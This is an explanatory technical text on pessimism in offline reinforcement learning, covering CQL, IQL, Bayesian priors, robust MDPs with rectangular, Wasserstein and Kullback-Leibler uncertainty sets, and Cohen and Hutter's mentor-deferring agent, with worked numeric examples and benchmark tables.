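A separate theorem covers the full algorithm, which also changes the policy during training. The theorem ignores sampling error and requires the new policy to stay close to the one implied by the current Q-values. In the two-action example, with π as the implied policy, the total variation distance between the two policies can be at most 0.64/1.8, or about 0.36. To keep the policies close, Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a lower learning rate than the Q-function.

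### From the table to a trained network

Usually CQL doesn't push down actions drawn from π exactly. It uses a distribution that puts more weight on actions with higher Q-values, and the two pushes then become

α × [ log of the sum over a of exp Q(s, a) − average Q-value of the logged actions ]

The first part is a smooth version of the maximum. For Q-values of 10 and 12, it is about 12.1. With continuous actions, the sum over actions can't be computed exactly, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it from ten random actions and ten actions from the current policy. If these samples miss an overrated action, the penalty doesn't directly lower its Q-value.

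More importantly, a network, unlike a table, can't change one Q-value by itself. Pushing down an unseen action also lowers similar logged actions, and pushing up the logged ones raises similar unseen ones. Kumar and colleagues extend their bound to Q-functions that are linear in fixed features, and to a network for a single small gradient step, assuming the network behaves as if it were linear in its parameters. In both cases, α also has to cancel the error from the model's limited ability to represent the true values, which nobody can measure without knowing those values. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

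Whether a trained network's estimates are too low is therefore an empirical question. Kumar and colleagues trained policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot on three datasets, ran them, and subtracted the return they actually got from the predicted value:

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the push up | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
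| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data but doesn't penalise Q-values. Only the two versions of CQL underestimated the policies' values, and the version that also raises Q-values for actions in the data was much less pessimistic, as the theory predicts. However, the evidence covers only one robot, and an average over states can be too low even when the estimates for some states are too high. Checking the bound also required running the policies, which a hospital could not do.

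They also compared the Q-values of logged actions with the highest Q-value among random actions. On data from an expert hopping policy, BEAR gave the best random action a higher Q-value than the logged one. This gap grew during training, and BEAR's policy eventually deteriorated. Under CQL, the logged actions generally had the higher Q-values.

### The original benchmark results

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of datasets for simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The data came from random, half-trained ("medium") or expert policies, from mixtures of these, or from human demonstrations. The scores for the robot locomotion tasks are averages over four training runs. A selection shows where CQL helped:

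| Dataset | Copying the data | Best of BEAR and two similar methods | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 9.8 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 36.1 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Walker, random-expert | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand with pen, partly cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL did about as well as earlier methods on data from a single policy. Its large gains came on data from a mixture of policies, where copying the average behaviour usually fails. It did no better than simply copying the behaviour in the data on the hopper's medium-expert dataset, and it did worse than copying on the pen task.

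When trained on 1% of a large dataset, CQL beat both comparison methods on all five Atari games tested. On Q*bert it scored 14,012, while the better comparison method scored 384. With 10% of the data, CQL still scored highest on three games but not on Seaquest or Asterix. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' earlier finding that methods without pessimism do well when the data are plentiful and varied.

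### Penalties on models, low estimates and implicit Q-learning

Some offline methods first learn a model of the environment from the log and then train the policy on simulated experience. The policy may then exploit the model's mistakes. Chatterjee (2026) summarises three remedies in *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)*. In MOReL, unfamiliar state-action pairs lead to an "unknown" state that the agent cannot leave. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward, for example one proportional to the disagreement among several models. COMBO applies a CQL-style penalty to the state-action pairs that the model generates, so it needs no explicit uncertainty estimate.

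Suppose the machine that can be driven gently or hard had a third setting, absent from the log, for which the model predicts a reward of 3 per step and a 5% breakdown rate. Without a penalty, the setting is worth 3/0.145, or 20.7, compared with 13.8 for hard driving. If MOReL's unknown state gives no reward, the setting is worth only its first reward of 3. Under MOPO with a penalty of 2 per step, it is worth 6.9. The policy avoids the setting under both methods if they flag it as unfamiliar, but disagreement between models won't reveal the problem if all of them make the same mistake.

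Ensembles apply the same idea directly to Q-values. The learner trains several networks from different starting points and uses the lowest estimate, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If three networks estimate 9, 12 and 15, the first rule gives 9 and the second, with a multiple of 1, gives about 9.6. In the 2020 hopper measurements, which used simple ensembles, even the lowest estimate from 20 networks was far too high. Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, say that later ensemble methods have worked well in practice, but criticize the computation they require and their weak theoretical basis.

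Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by never using the Q-value of an action outside the data. It estimates a state's value from the Q-values of logged actions using an expectile, an average that weights errors above and below it differently. If half the logged actions are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the 0.5 expectile is the ordinary mean of 5 and the 0.9 expectile is 9. A high expectile is close to the value of the best logged action and requires no estimate for unlogged ones. IQL then trains a policy to copy the logged actions, giving more weight to those whose Q-values exceed the state's value. It has no term that lowers Q-values, so it doesn't provide a lower bound like CQL's, even in theory.

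### When the penalty is too large

CQL's penalty measures distance from the data policy, so it can penalise a good policy merely because most of the data are bad. If half the logged actions in a state are an expert's choice, the penalty for a policy that always makes that choice is α(1/0.5 − 1) = α. If only a tenth are, the penalty is 9α, however clearly the rewards show that the expert was right.

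Zhang and colleagues tested CQL on mixtures of random and expert data for two simulated robots, with a million samples in each mixture. CQL's score fell as they raised the random share from 50% to 90%. They attribute this to excessive conservatism and to the scarcity of valuable samples in training. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, because a larger random share also meant fewer expert samples.

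Their remedy groups similar samples and trains more often on the rare groups. It also removes the penalty wherever the χ² divergence is below a tolerance Δ, and reduces it by Δ elsewhere. They report better scores than existing methods on most tasks. But where the penalty is zero, nothing offsets sampling error, so no finite α can satisfy the condition in their theorem, and their lower bound is safe there only if sampling error is negligible. Calibrated Q-learning, which *SMAC* (2026) describes alongside CQL, instead uses the returns observed in the data to limit how far values are pushed down.

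### Tying the penalty to uncertainty

Three methods from 2026 try to make the penalty depend on what the data leave unknown. Valdettaro and colleagues start from a prior belief that every action is poor and let the data raise the estimates. Suppose that in the two-arm log this prior counts as four observations of 0 for each arm. Arm A, with 400 samples averaging 0.70, gets an estimate of 0.69. Arm B, with 4 samples averaging 0.90, gets 0.45, so the learner takes A. With a hundred times the data, B's estimate rises to 0.89 and the learner switches to B. Unlike CQL with a fixed α, this rule responds to the number of samples.

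The learner maximises the average over its updated belief and not a worst case. Valdettaro and colleagues prefer this because guarding against the worst case can do much harm to average performance. For finite environments without chance in rewards or transitions, they prove that a low enough prior mean and a large enough prior variance rank every action whose value the data determine above every action whose value they don't. The version for neural networks keeps only the average estimate, and adds to the ordinary loss a term

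α × [average of (Q(s, a) − μ)² over the current policy's actions]

where μ is the prior mean. This term pulls an unlogged action towards μ and stops there, whereas CQL's push has no floor.

Valdettaro and colleagues' method averages 76.9 over 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 67.3 for CQL, 68.9 for IQL and 49.6 for copying the data. TD3+BC, which only adds a copying term to a standard algorithm, averages 67.6, so by this measure CQL's more elaborate penalty brought no advantage. Valdettaro and colleagues took the baseline scores from a 2022 paper rather than rerunning the older methods, and they tuned their own method for each task. Scores can also vary a lot between training runs. On the hopper's medium data, CQL scores 53.0 with a standard deviation of 28.5, and the new method scores 72.2 with a standard deviation of 20.0.

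Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, adjusts IQL's expectile for each state. UNIQ uses conformal prediction, which sets aside part of the data, measures how far the predictions miss there, and chooses a margin wide enough to cover a set share of the misses. It lowers the expectile as the margin widens. UNIQ beat IQL on the walking robot and on data collected over the course of another agent's training, using about a tenth of the memory of a leading ensemble method. Upadhyay also reports cases in which it did worse and doesn't claim the best results overall. The conformal guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it does require new cases to be drawn in the same way as those set aside, and a policy that departs from the logged behaviour breaks that condition.

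Chatterjee's BCPO subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the agent's belief from each Q-value and penalises distance from a copy of the data policy. For finite MDPs, Chatterjee claims to prove that repeating the pessimistic update converges to a lower bound on the true value. The proof requires each update to shrink differences between estimates, but its own calculation allows an update to multiply them by up to γ(1 + b), where b is the error margin for transitions. With γ = 0.9, this factor is below 1 only if b is below 1/9. Even with two states, two actions and an error probability of 0.1, that requires about 710 samples for every state-action pair, counting those the prior stands for. Chatterjee treats the excess as a harmless constant, but convergence doesn't follow when the factor is above 1. The benchmark evidence comes from CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, with a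 log of 3,030 steps.

### Choosing the penalty without trying the policy

Every method here has at least one setting that controls how cautious it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as the common range for CQL's α. Kumar and colleagues mostly adjusted α automatically. They set a limit on the gap between the smooth maximum and the average Q-value of the logged actions, so that α rises when the gap is above the limit and falls towards zero when it is below. This worked better than a fixed α on the robot tasks and far better in the mazes, but they still had to choose the limit. They used 10 for the locomotion robots and 5 for the kitchen and robot-hand tasks.

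In supervised learning, engineers choose such settings by measuring errors on data they set aside. An offline log doesn't contain the true value of a new policy to compare an estimate with, and Kumar and colleagues list the lack of a counterpart to validation error as an open problem. Benchmark studies can avoid this problem by running the policies. Valdettaro and colleagues report the settings that scored best when tested in the true environments, but offline learning is supposed to work without such tests. Their scores therefore show how the method can perform when well tuned, and someone with only a log should expect lower scores.

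They did vary the strength of their penalty on one task, the half-cheetah's medium data. Weakening it improved the score up to a point, but then training became unstable and performance suffered. Making it too strong lowered performance gradually. If this pattern is general, someone who can't test should err towards too strong a penalty. That advice assumes that the logged rewards are right. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) disputes that more conservatism is safer for reasoning models that later train online with a flawed reward.

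## Robust Markov decision processes and their uncertainty sets

In a robust MDP, the designer states directly which errors about the environment to protect against, as an uncertainty set of transition probabilities. By contrast, it is hard to say what setting CQL's α to 5 protects against, because that value doesn't correspond to any particular error. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) cites a 1973 study of robust MDPs by Satia and Lave. Most current methods build on results from 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that a computer can solve a robust MDP much like an ordinary one if the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action. In 2013, Wiesemann and co-authors extended this to sets in which the worst case is chosen separately for each state but not for each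 action. Researchers have since applied robust MDPs to medical decisions, energy systems and the disruption of nuclear weapons projects.

### State-action and state rectangularity

An uncertainty set is state-action rectangular, or sa-rectangular, if it has a separate range of transition probabilities for each state-action pair and contains every combination of choices from those ranges. It is state rectangular, or s-rectangular, if it has one range for each state, covering all actions in that state jointly. The probabilities for two actions in the same state may then depend on each other, but probabilities in different states may not.

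Suppose a plant must choose one of two pumps for the day. Dry weather stops pump 1 and wet weather stops pump 2, so pump 1 works with probability p and pump 2 with probability 1 − p. The operators know only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8. A working pump earns 100.

An sa-rectangular set leaves out the link between the pumps, so in its worst model each pump works only 20% of the time and every policy is worth 20. An s-rectangular set can keep the link. Always choosing the same pump is then still worth 20 in the worst case, but choosing by a coin toss is worth 50 whatever p is.

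Randomising helps here because a model that is bad for one action is good for the other. It can't help with an sa-rectangular set, where each action has its own worst-case value and a mixture has their average value, which is never above the highest. With an s-rectangular set, the only optimal policies may be randomised, and their probabilities can be irrational. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two states and two actions in which the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

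Random policies also have practical drawbacks. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) point out in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* that a hospital that randomised between treatments would face resistance and questions of liability, and that a self-driving car that reacts differently to identical situations is hard to certify. A designer may therefore prefer a deterministic policy even if a random one has a better worst case.

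### The robust Bellman equation

For an sa-rectangular set, with U(s, a) as the range for action a in state s, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of the sum over s′ of p(s′) × V(s′) ]

For an s-rectangular set, the agent chooses a mixture m that gives each action a probability m(a), and a single minimum covers all the actions together:

V(s) = max over m of min over p in U(s) of the sum over a of m(a) × [ R(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of p(s′ | a) × V(s′) ]

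The machine can be driven gently or hard, and the set contains breakdown rates from 2% to 20% for hard driving. If a running machine is worth 10, gentle driving gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Hard driving gives 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 9.2, because the minimum occurs at the 20% rate. The larger figure matches the assumed value of 10, so the equation holds and the agent drives gently.

A computer can solve the equation by repeated passes, as in an ordinary MDP, and the error bound shrinks at the same rate. Each pass takes more work because the computer must also find the minimum. Ho and colleagues give algorithms for several common s-rectangular sets. These algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

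Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the model. Grand-Clément explains that, for a fixed policy, the adversary faces its own MDP with the same states and rewards of the opposite sign. The adversary's "actions" in each state are the transition probabilities that the set allows there. The Bellman equation works in an ordinary MDP because choosing an action in one state doesn't restrict the choice in any other. Rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom, so the calculation can proceed one state at a time by dynamic programming.

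Now suppose the two pumps are at different sites, and the day starts at either site with equal probability. The same p applies to both, so the plant earns 50 on average whatever p is. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case at each site separately. This is 20 at both sites, so the equation gives 20, which is the answer to a different problem where the weather can be dry at one site and wet at the other.

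Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones that work with dynamic programming in general. Their proof uses the condition that, for any rewards and next-state values, a single model in the set must be the worst in every state. With pumps at two sites, no model meets this condition because p = 0.2 is worst at one site and p = 0.8 is worst at the other.

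### What happens without rectangularity

For general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and co-authors that uses one of these problems, deciding whether a map of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once.

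Let the states be n places on such a map, with no decisions to make, and let the agent earn 1 whenever it is at home. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities that use only existing roads and for which the probabilities of entering each place also add up to 1. This last requirement links the states, so the set isn't rectangular. It also means that the agent returns home in at most n steps on average. The adversary makes visits home as rare as possible, but the return can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that value only if every trip home takes exactly n steps. The adversary can achieve this only if the map has a round trip through all n places, so computing the worst-case return would determine whether the round trip exists.

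The best policy may also have to use the agent's history. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ in which action leads to the reward. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past tosses a coin for every choice and has a value of 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice, then repeats that action if it led to the reward and switches if it didn't, has a value of 4.29 in either model.

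This set is s-rectangular, but it isn't convex, because it leaves out the models in between. If it also contained the model in which both actions give a reward half the time, the agent could learn nothing useful from the first result, and the coin-tossing policy would be optimal again. For every convex s-rectangular set, some policy that ignores the past is optimal. An agent that follows such a policy doesn't use its experience to work out which model is true, even when it could.

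### Less cautious sets

Rectangular sets let the worst case occur in every state at once, which Wu and colleagues say rarely happens in practice. Suppose a task has ten stages, each of which fails 1% of the time in the nominal model and 10% of the time at worst. The nominal chance of completing the task is about 90%. With a rectangular set, the worst-case chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a pessimistic agent might refuse a task that is quite safe.

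Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed letting the adversary change the probabilities of at most k state-action pairs, in a model they called "lightning does not strike twice". With k = 2, the worst case for the ten-stage task is 75%. This limit makes the calculation much harder. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, finding the worst-case value of even a fixed policy is NP-hard. If only the rewards are uncertain, a computer can find the best randomized policy efficiently, but Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even when there are two stages and the adversary may change only one reward. For that case, they give an algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best worst-case reward. With more stages and a larger k, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share unless P = NP.

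Dynamic programming becomes possible again if the adversary chooses its deviations during the episode, because the state can then include the remaining budget. Mannor and co-authors extended this version to what they call k-rectangular sets.

Another proposal, r-rectangularity, models every transition as a mixture of r underlying distributions. The weights are known but the distributions are uncertain, so a change in one distribution affects many states together. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that when rewards don't depend on the next state, this is no less cautious than using a larger, rectangular set, because each policy has the same worst-case value in both. The worst version of each underlying distribution is the one with the lowest average next-state value, and it is the same for every state and action, so one model is the worst everywhere. When rewards do depend on the next state,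 evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single underlying distribution, by a proof that Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding.

A more practical way to reduce caution is to use an s-rectangular set with a budget for each state. Ho and colleagues limit the sum of the deviations over all the actions in a state, so the adversary can't choose the worst case for every action there. They say that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies than sa-rectangular ones, for example when the designer estimates the set from data. The budget doesn't stop the adversary from choosing the worst case in many states at once, so a designer who used it for the ten-stage task, with one action per stage, would still get 35%.

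### A backup with total-variation sets

A common uncertainty set contains every distribution within a certain distance, called the radius, of the nominal probabilities. The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose that action A leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a failure worth 0 otherwise, while action B leads to a state worth 88 for certain. No state is worth less than 0, and immediate rewards and discounting are left out. The agent has much more data on B, so its radius is 0.02, compared with 0.2 for A. The adversary moves as much probability as it can from the best outcome to the worst:

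| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | 90 | 88 |
| Radius | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Worst case | 100 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 88 with probability 0.98, otherwise 0 |
| Robust value | 70 | 86.24 |
| Difference from nominal | 20 | 1.76 |

An ordinary planner takes A and a robust planner takes B. The adversary's move has the same effect as subtracting a penalty from the nominal value:

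robust value = nominal value − radius × (best outcome − worst state)

Here, "best outcome" means the best one with positive nominal probability. The formula is exact if this outcome's nominal probability is at least the radius. Otherwise the adversary must take the remaining probability from less valuable outcomes, and the penalty is smaller than the formula gives.

If the radius comes from sample counts, the penalty is an ordinary confidence margin. When an action has only two possible outcomes, the total-variation distance is the error in one probability. If the designer accepts a 10% chance of error for each action, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of √(log(20)/(2n)), which is 0.2 for 38 samples and 0.02 for about 3,750. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, like the margins in pessimistic value iteration. The earlier table for the machine was a robust backup of this kind, because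 planning with a 5% breakdown rate and subtracting 0.15 times the value of the remaining steps gives the same result as planning with a 20% rate.

Conversely, a designer can turn any penalty on a state-action pair into an uncertainty set, as long as the penalised value is no lower than what the worst next state would give. The main practical difference is that a robust planner recalculates the penalty as its value estimates change, while a penalty the designer fixes in advance stays the same. A radius of 0.02 lowers B's value by 1.76 here, but would lower it by ten times as much if all the values were ten times as large.

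For s-rectangular sets, the penalty also depends on how the policy mixes its actions. Ho and colleagues describe a 2021 result by Derman and co-authors that equates s-rectangular robust MDPs with MDPs that have two regularising penalties, which makes solving them almost as fast as ordinary planning. However, the worst-case probabilities in these sets may be negative or not add up to 1, so the policies can be too cautious, and the sets have to be small.

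### Total variation, Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler sets

Total variation measures how much probability moves but not where it goes, so the adversary can send probability to the worst state in the whole model, even if the agent couldn't reach that state in one step. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far probability moves, using a distance that the designer specifies between every two states. In its simplest version, the size of a change is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

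Suppose that a failure is at distance 10 from B's normal outcome, and an outcome slightly worse than normal, worth 80, is at distance 1. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.2, the adversary can move 2% of the probability to the failure, which lowers the expected value by 1.76, or 20% to the nearby outcome, which lowers it by 1.6. It chooses the failure. If the failure were at distance 20, the adversary could move only 1% there, for a loss of 0.88, and would choose the nearby outcome instead. The protection therefore depends on how well the designer's distances reflect which errors are plausible.

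The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution q from the nominal distribution p is

the sum over s′ of q(s′) × log( q(s′) / p(s′) )

If p(s′) is zero and q(s′) isn't, the ratio q(s′)/p(s′) is infinite, so every model in a Kullback-Leibler set has to give zero probability to whatever the nominal model rules out. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) make this restriction explicit in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* and don't impose it on total-variation and Wasserstein sets.

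This matters a great deal for rare failures. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.154 lowers A's value to 70, as the total-variation set did. But B keeps its full 88, with this or any other radius, because its nominal probability of failure is zero. The table shows B's worst case under the same radius when the nominal model gives failure a small probability instead:

| Nominal probability that B fails | Worst-case probability | B's robust value |
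|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% | 83.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2% | 85.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 88 |

Reducing the nominal probability of failure by a factor of ten makes little difference, but setting it to zero removes the protection. A designer who estimates probabilities from the frequencies in a log that contains no failures gets zero. A robust agent with such an uncertainty set never takes an unseen failure into account, however large the set's radius.

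One remedy is to give every possible outcome a small nominal probability. Another is to swap p and q in the formula, which gives a measure that Ho and colleagues list as the Burg entropy. A radius of 0.02 would then allow B to fail 2% of the time. Neither remedy helps with an outcome that isn't among the model's states, and total-variation and Wasserstein sets don't help either. The adversary could shift probability to B's failure only because the designer had listed that failure as a state and given it a low value.

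### Estimation error and changes between training and deployment

A designer can use an uncertainty set to guard against having too little data, or against an environment that changes after training. The mathematics is the same, but the set's radius has a different meaning in each case.

When the uncertainty set covers estimation error, its radius should shrink as the dataset grows, and the robust MDP is a form of offline pessimism.

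An uncertainty set that covers a change between training and deployment should not shrink as training data grows. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that train in one environment, such as a simulator, and then work in another with slightly different dynamics. A billion simulated steps would determine the simulator's transition probabilities almost exactly, but they wouldn't show how far the real world differs from the simulator, so the designer has to choose the set's radius from other knowledge.

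Distributionally robust reinforcement learning usually concerns this kind of change. The agent collects samples from the nominal environment and tries to learn the policy with the best worst-case value over an uncertainty set of fixed radius around that environment. The agent knows the centre of the set only approximately, so it faces sampling error in addition to the uncertainty the set represents. Researchers measure progress by sample complexity, the number of samples that suffice to learn a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible.

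Most of this theory is about discounted returns. Lu and colleagues study the long-run average reward per step instead. They assume a generative model, which means that the learner can request samples of any action in any state, unlike an offline learner. Apart from constants and logarithms, their method learns a policy within ε of the best with

|S| × |A| × span² / (p_min² × ε²)

samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The span is the difference between the best and the worst starting state, measured in total reward over the long run. The bound holds for both kinds of rectangularity and for total-variation, Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler sets. Lu and colleagues call it the first such result under weak communication, a fairly mild assumption about which states can reach each other.

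The bound is 50 billion samples for a problem with 100 states, 5 actions, a span of 10, a rarest transition probability of 1% and an ε of 0.1. Lowering that probability to 0.1% would make the bound a hundred times larger. Lu and colleagues also list a 2026 bound by Yang and co-authors for sa-rectangular total-variation sets, which doesn't depend on the rarest transition. With a radius of 0.2 and the other figures unchanged, it is 1.5 million samples. However, it requires that the agent end up circulating among a single group of states whatever it does. Both figures are upper limits, so part of the gap may come from how tight the proofs are rather than how hard the problems are.

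The average-reward criterion handles permanent failures poorly. The machine that stays broken once it breaks satisfies neither assumption, because a gently driven machine runs forever and a broken one never runs again. For total-variation sets, Lu and colleagues' theory applies at any positive radius, even if the nominal model isn't weakly communicating. But a positive radius also lets the adversary eventually break even a gently driven machine and keep it broken. Every policy then has a worst-case average reward of zero, so the criterion doesn't distinguish careful driving from reckless driving. Discounting restores the distinction, because a later breakdown loses less discounted reward.

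Gu and colleagues also analyse a version that replaces the radius with a penalty. The adversary may choose any distribution, but each unit of probability it moves adds σ to the agent's value. It therefore moves probability away from an outcome only if that outcome exceeds the worst state by more than σ, which has the same effect as capping every outcome at that level. With σ = 80, A is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 and B is worth 80. Like a fixed radius, this cap does not depend on how many samples the agent has.

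Their algorithm learns while interacting with the training environment and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. To handle large state spaces, it applies the r-rectangular idea to linear MDPs with d features. Over K episodes of H steps, its average shortfall is at most of order d²H²/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many episodes halve the bound. They tested it in a simulated linear MDP. The algorithm is pessimistic about how the environment may change after training, because the agent can't test the deployment environment in advance, but it adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, which the agent can test during training.

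## An agent that plans for the worst and defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent has an uncertainty set of world-models that predict the next observation and reward from the agent's whole history and its next action. Unlike a robust planner, it has no list of states. The class of world-models can include every one that a computer program can compute. The agent is never reset, and at any step it can let a mentor choose the action.

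### How the agent decides whether to act

The agent starts with a prior weight for each world-model and for each mentor-model, which is a guess at the policy the mentor follows. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are on the same scale. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours the models that predicted the latest events best. The mentor-models' weights change only when the mentor has chosen an action.
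2. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models it has kept. Call this value Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and works out the value X of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
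5. It draws a random positive margin Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action that its own policy recommends.

Suppose there are three world-models and two policies:

| World-model | Weight | Value of routine policy | Value of novel policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps A and B and prefers the novel policy, which is worth at least 0.7 in both. With β = 0.98, it must also keep C. The novel policy's worst case drops to 0, so the agent prefers the routine policy and Y is 0.5. If the agent then draws a world-model and a mentor-model, and the mentor-model is worth 0.8 in that world-model, the mentor's value exceeds Y by 0.3. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, the agent defers with probability 0.15.

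X can exceed Y by at most 1, so with this choice of Z the comparison makes the agent defer at most half the time. The agent is certain to defer only when its pessimistic value is zero. The comparison lets the agent learn from a mentor who may know better, while the rule about zero stops it from acting when every option might be disastrous.

The mentor chooses actions and never has to veto the agent's. Cohen and Hutter see a risk in relying on vetoes, because a mentor may not recognise a disastrous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor ever to take by accident.

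### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is one of the agent's world-models and that the mentor's policy is one of its mentor-models. They also assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some small positive number. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring tends to zero.

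The idea is that a lasting gap between the mentor and the agent would correct itself. If the mentor kept looking better than the agent's own policy by some fixed amount, the agent would keep deferring with a probability that didn't shrink, and would keep seeing where the mentor's actions lead. Any world-model that kept enough weight to stay in the set would have to predict those results more and more accurately, so the worst-case value of copying the mentor would rise towards its true value. Because the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, it would come to do at least as well as the mentor by itself.

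The proof gives no rate, so how long this takes is unknown. The number of deferrals may also be unlimited even if the probability of deferring goes to zero. If the probability at step t were 1/t, the mentor could expect about 14 requests in the first million steps, and the total would keep growing without limit.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) raises the more serious objection that the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from whatever position the agent has already reached. If the agent wrecks its only car at step 5, the mentor couldn't do any better from there, so the agent counts as a success. Cohen and Hutter themselves note that in general environments such traps rule out regret bounds, which limit the total reward lost to mistakes. Their agent's safety therefore has to come from a separate theorem.

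### The theorem on respecting precedent

In this theorem, an event E is anything that a program can detect from the history and the next action, such as the deletion of a company's last backup. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that, over the agent's whole lifetime, either E never happens or the mentor takes the action that first causes it.

E can't be too hard to recognise. If the world-models include everything a program can compute in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the history), then E can be any event that a program can recognise in polynomial time. The designers don't have to define E or even think of it.

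The proof pairs the true environment, μ, with a pessimistic model, μ_E, that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after that. A program for μ_E only has to run μ and check for E at each step, so μ_E is also in the class and has a positive weight. Until E happens, no data can change the ratio of the two models' weights, c_E, because their predictions are the same.

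The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β, so if the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent must have kept it. Any action that causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers another policy if one has a positive pessimistic value, and defers to the mentor if none does.

This argument could fail only if the weight of μ, and with it the weight of μ_E, fell too low. The true model can lose weight through misleading observations, but it is unlikely to lose much. By a standard result called Doob's martingale inequality, the probability that its weight ever falls to 1/c of the starting value w(μ) is at most 1/c. Therefore

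probability that the agent causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

The same β works for every event with an equally large c_E. The failure probabilities don't accumulate across events, because all of these guarantees hold at once as long as the weight of μ stays high enough.

A corollary applies the theorem to the event "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take". If a program can check for this event within the limits, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action tends to zero as β approaches 1.

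### How much pessimism the bound requires

Suppose that each extra bit in a model's program halves its prior weight, and that checking for E takes 20 extra bits, so that c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose also that the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and that the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ × 0.01, or about 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent has to take into account world-models that together hold all but about a ten-billionth of its belief. With β = 0.95, the bound on the failure probability is about 5 million, which gives no guarantee because a probability is never more than 1.

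Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor w(μ) matters less than it seems. The mentor could choose all the actions for an initial period, and the agent's beliefs at the end of it would then serve as the prior. By that time the true model could have a large weight. The effect on the required pessimism is as follows:

| Extra bits to check for E | w(μ) | Largest 1 − β for a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
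| 20 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 100 | 0.9 | 7 × 10⁻³³ |

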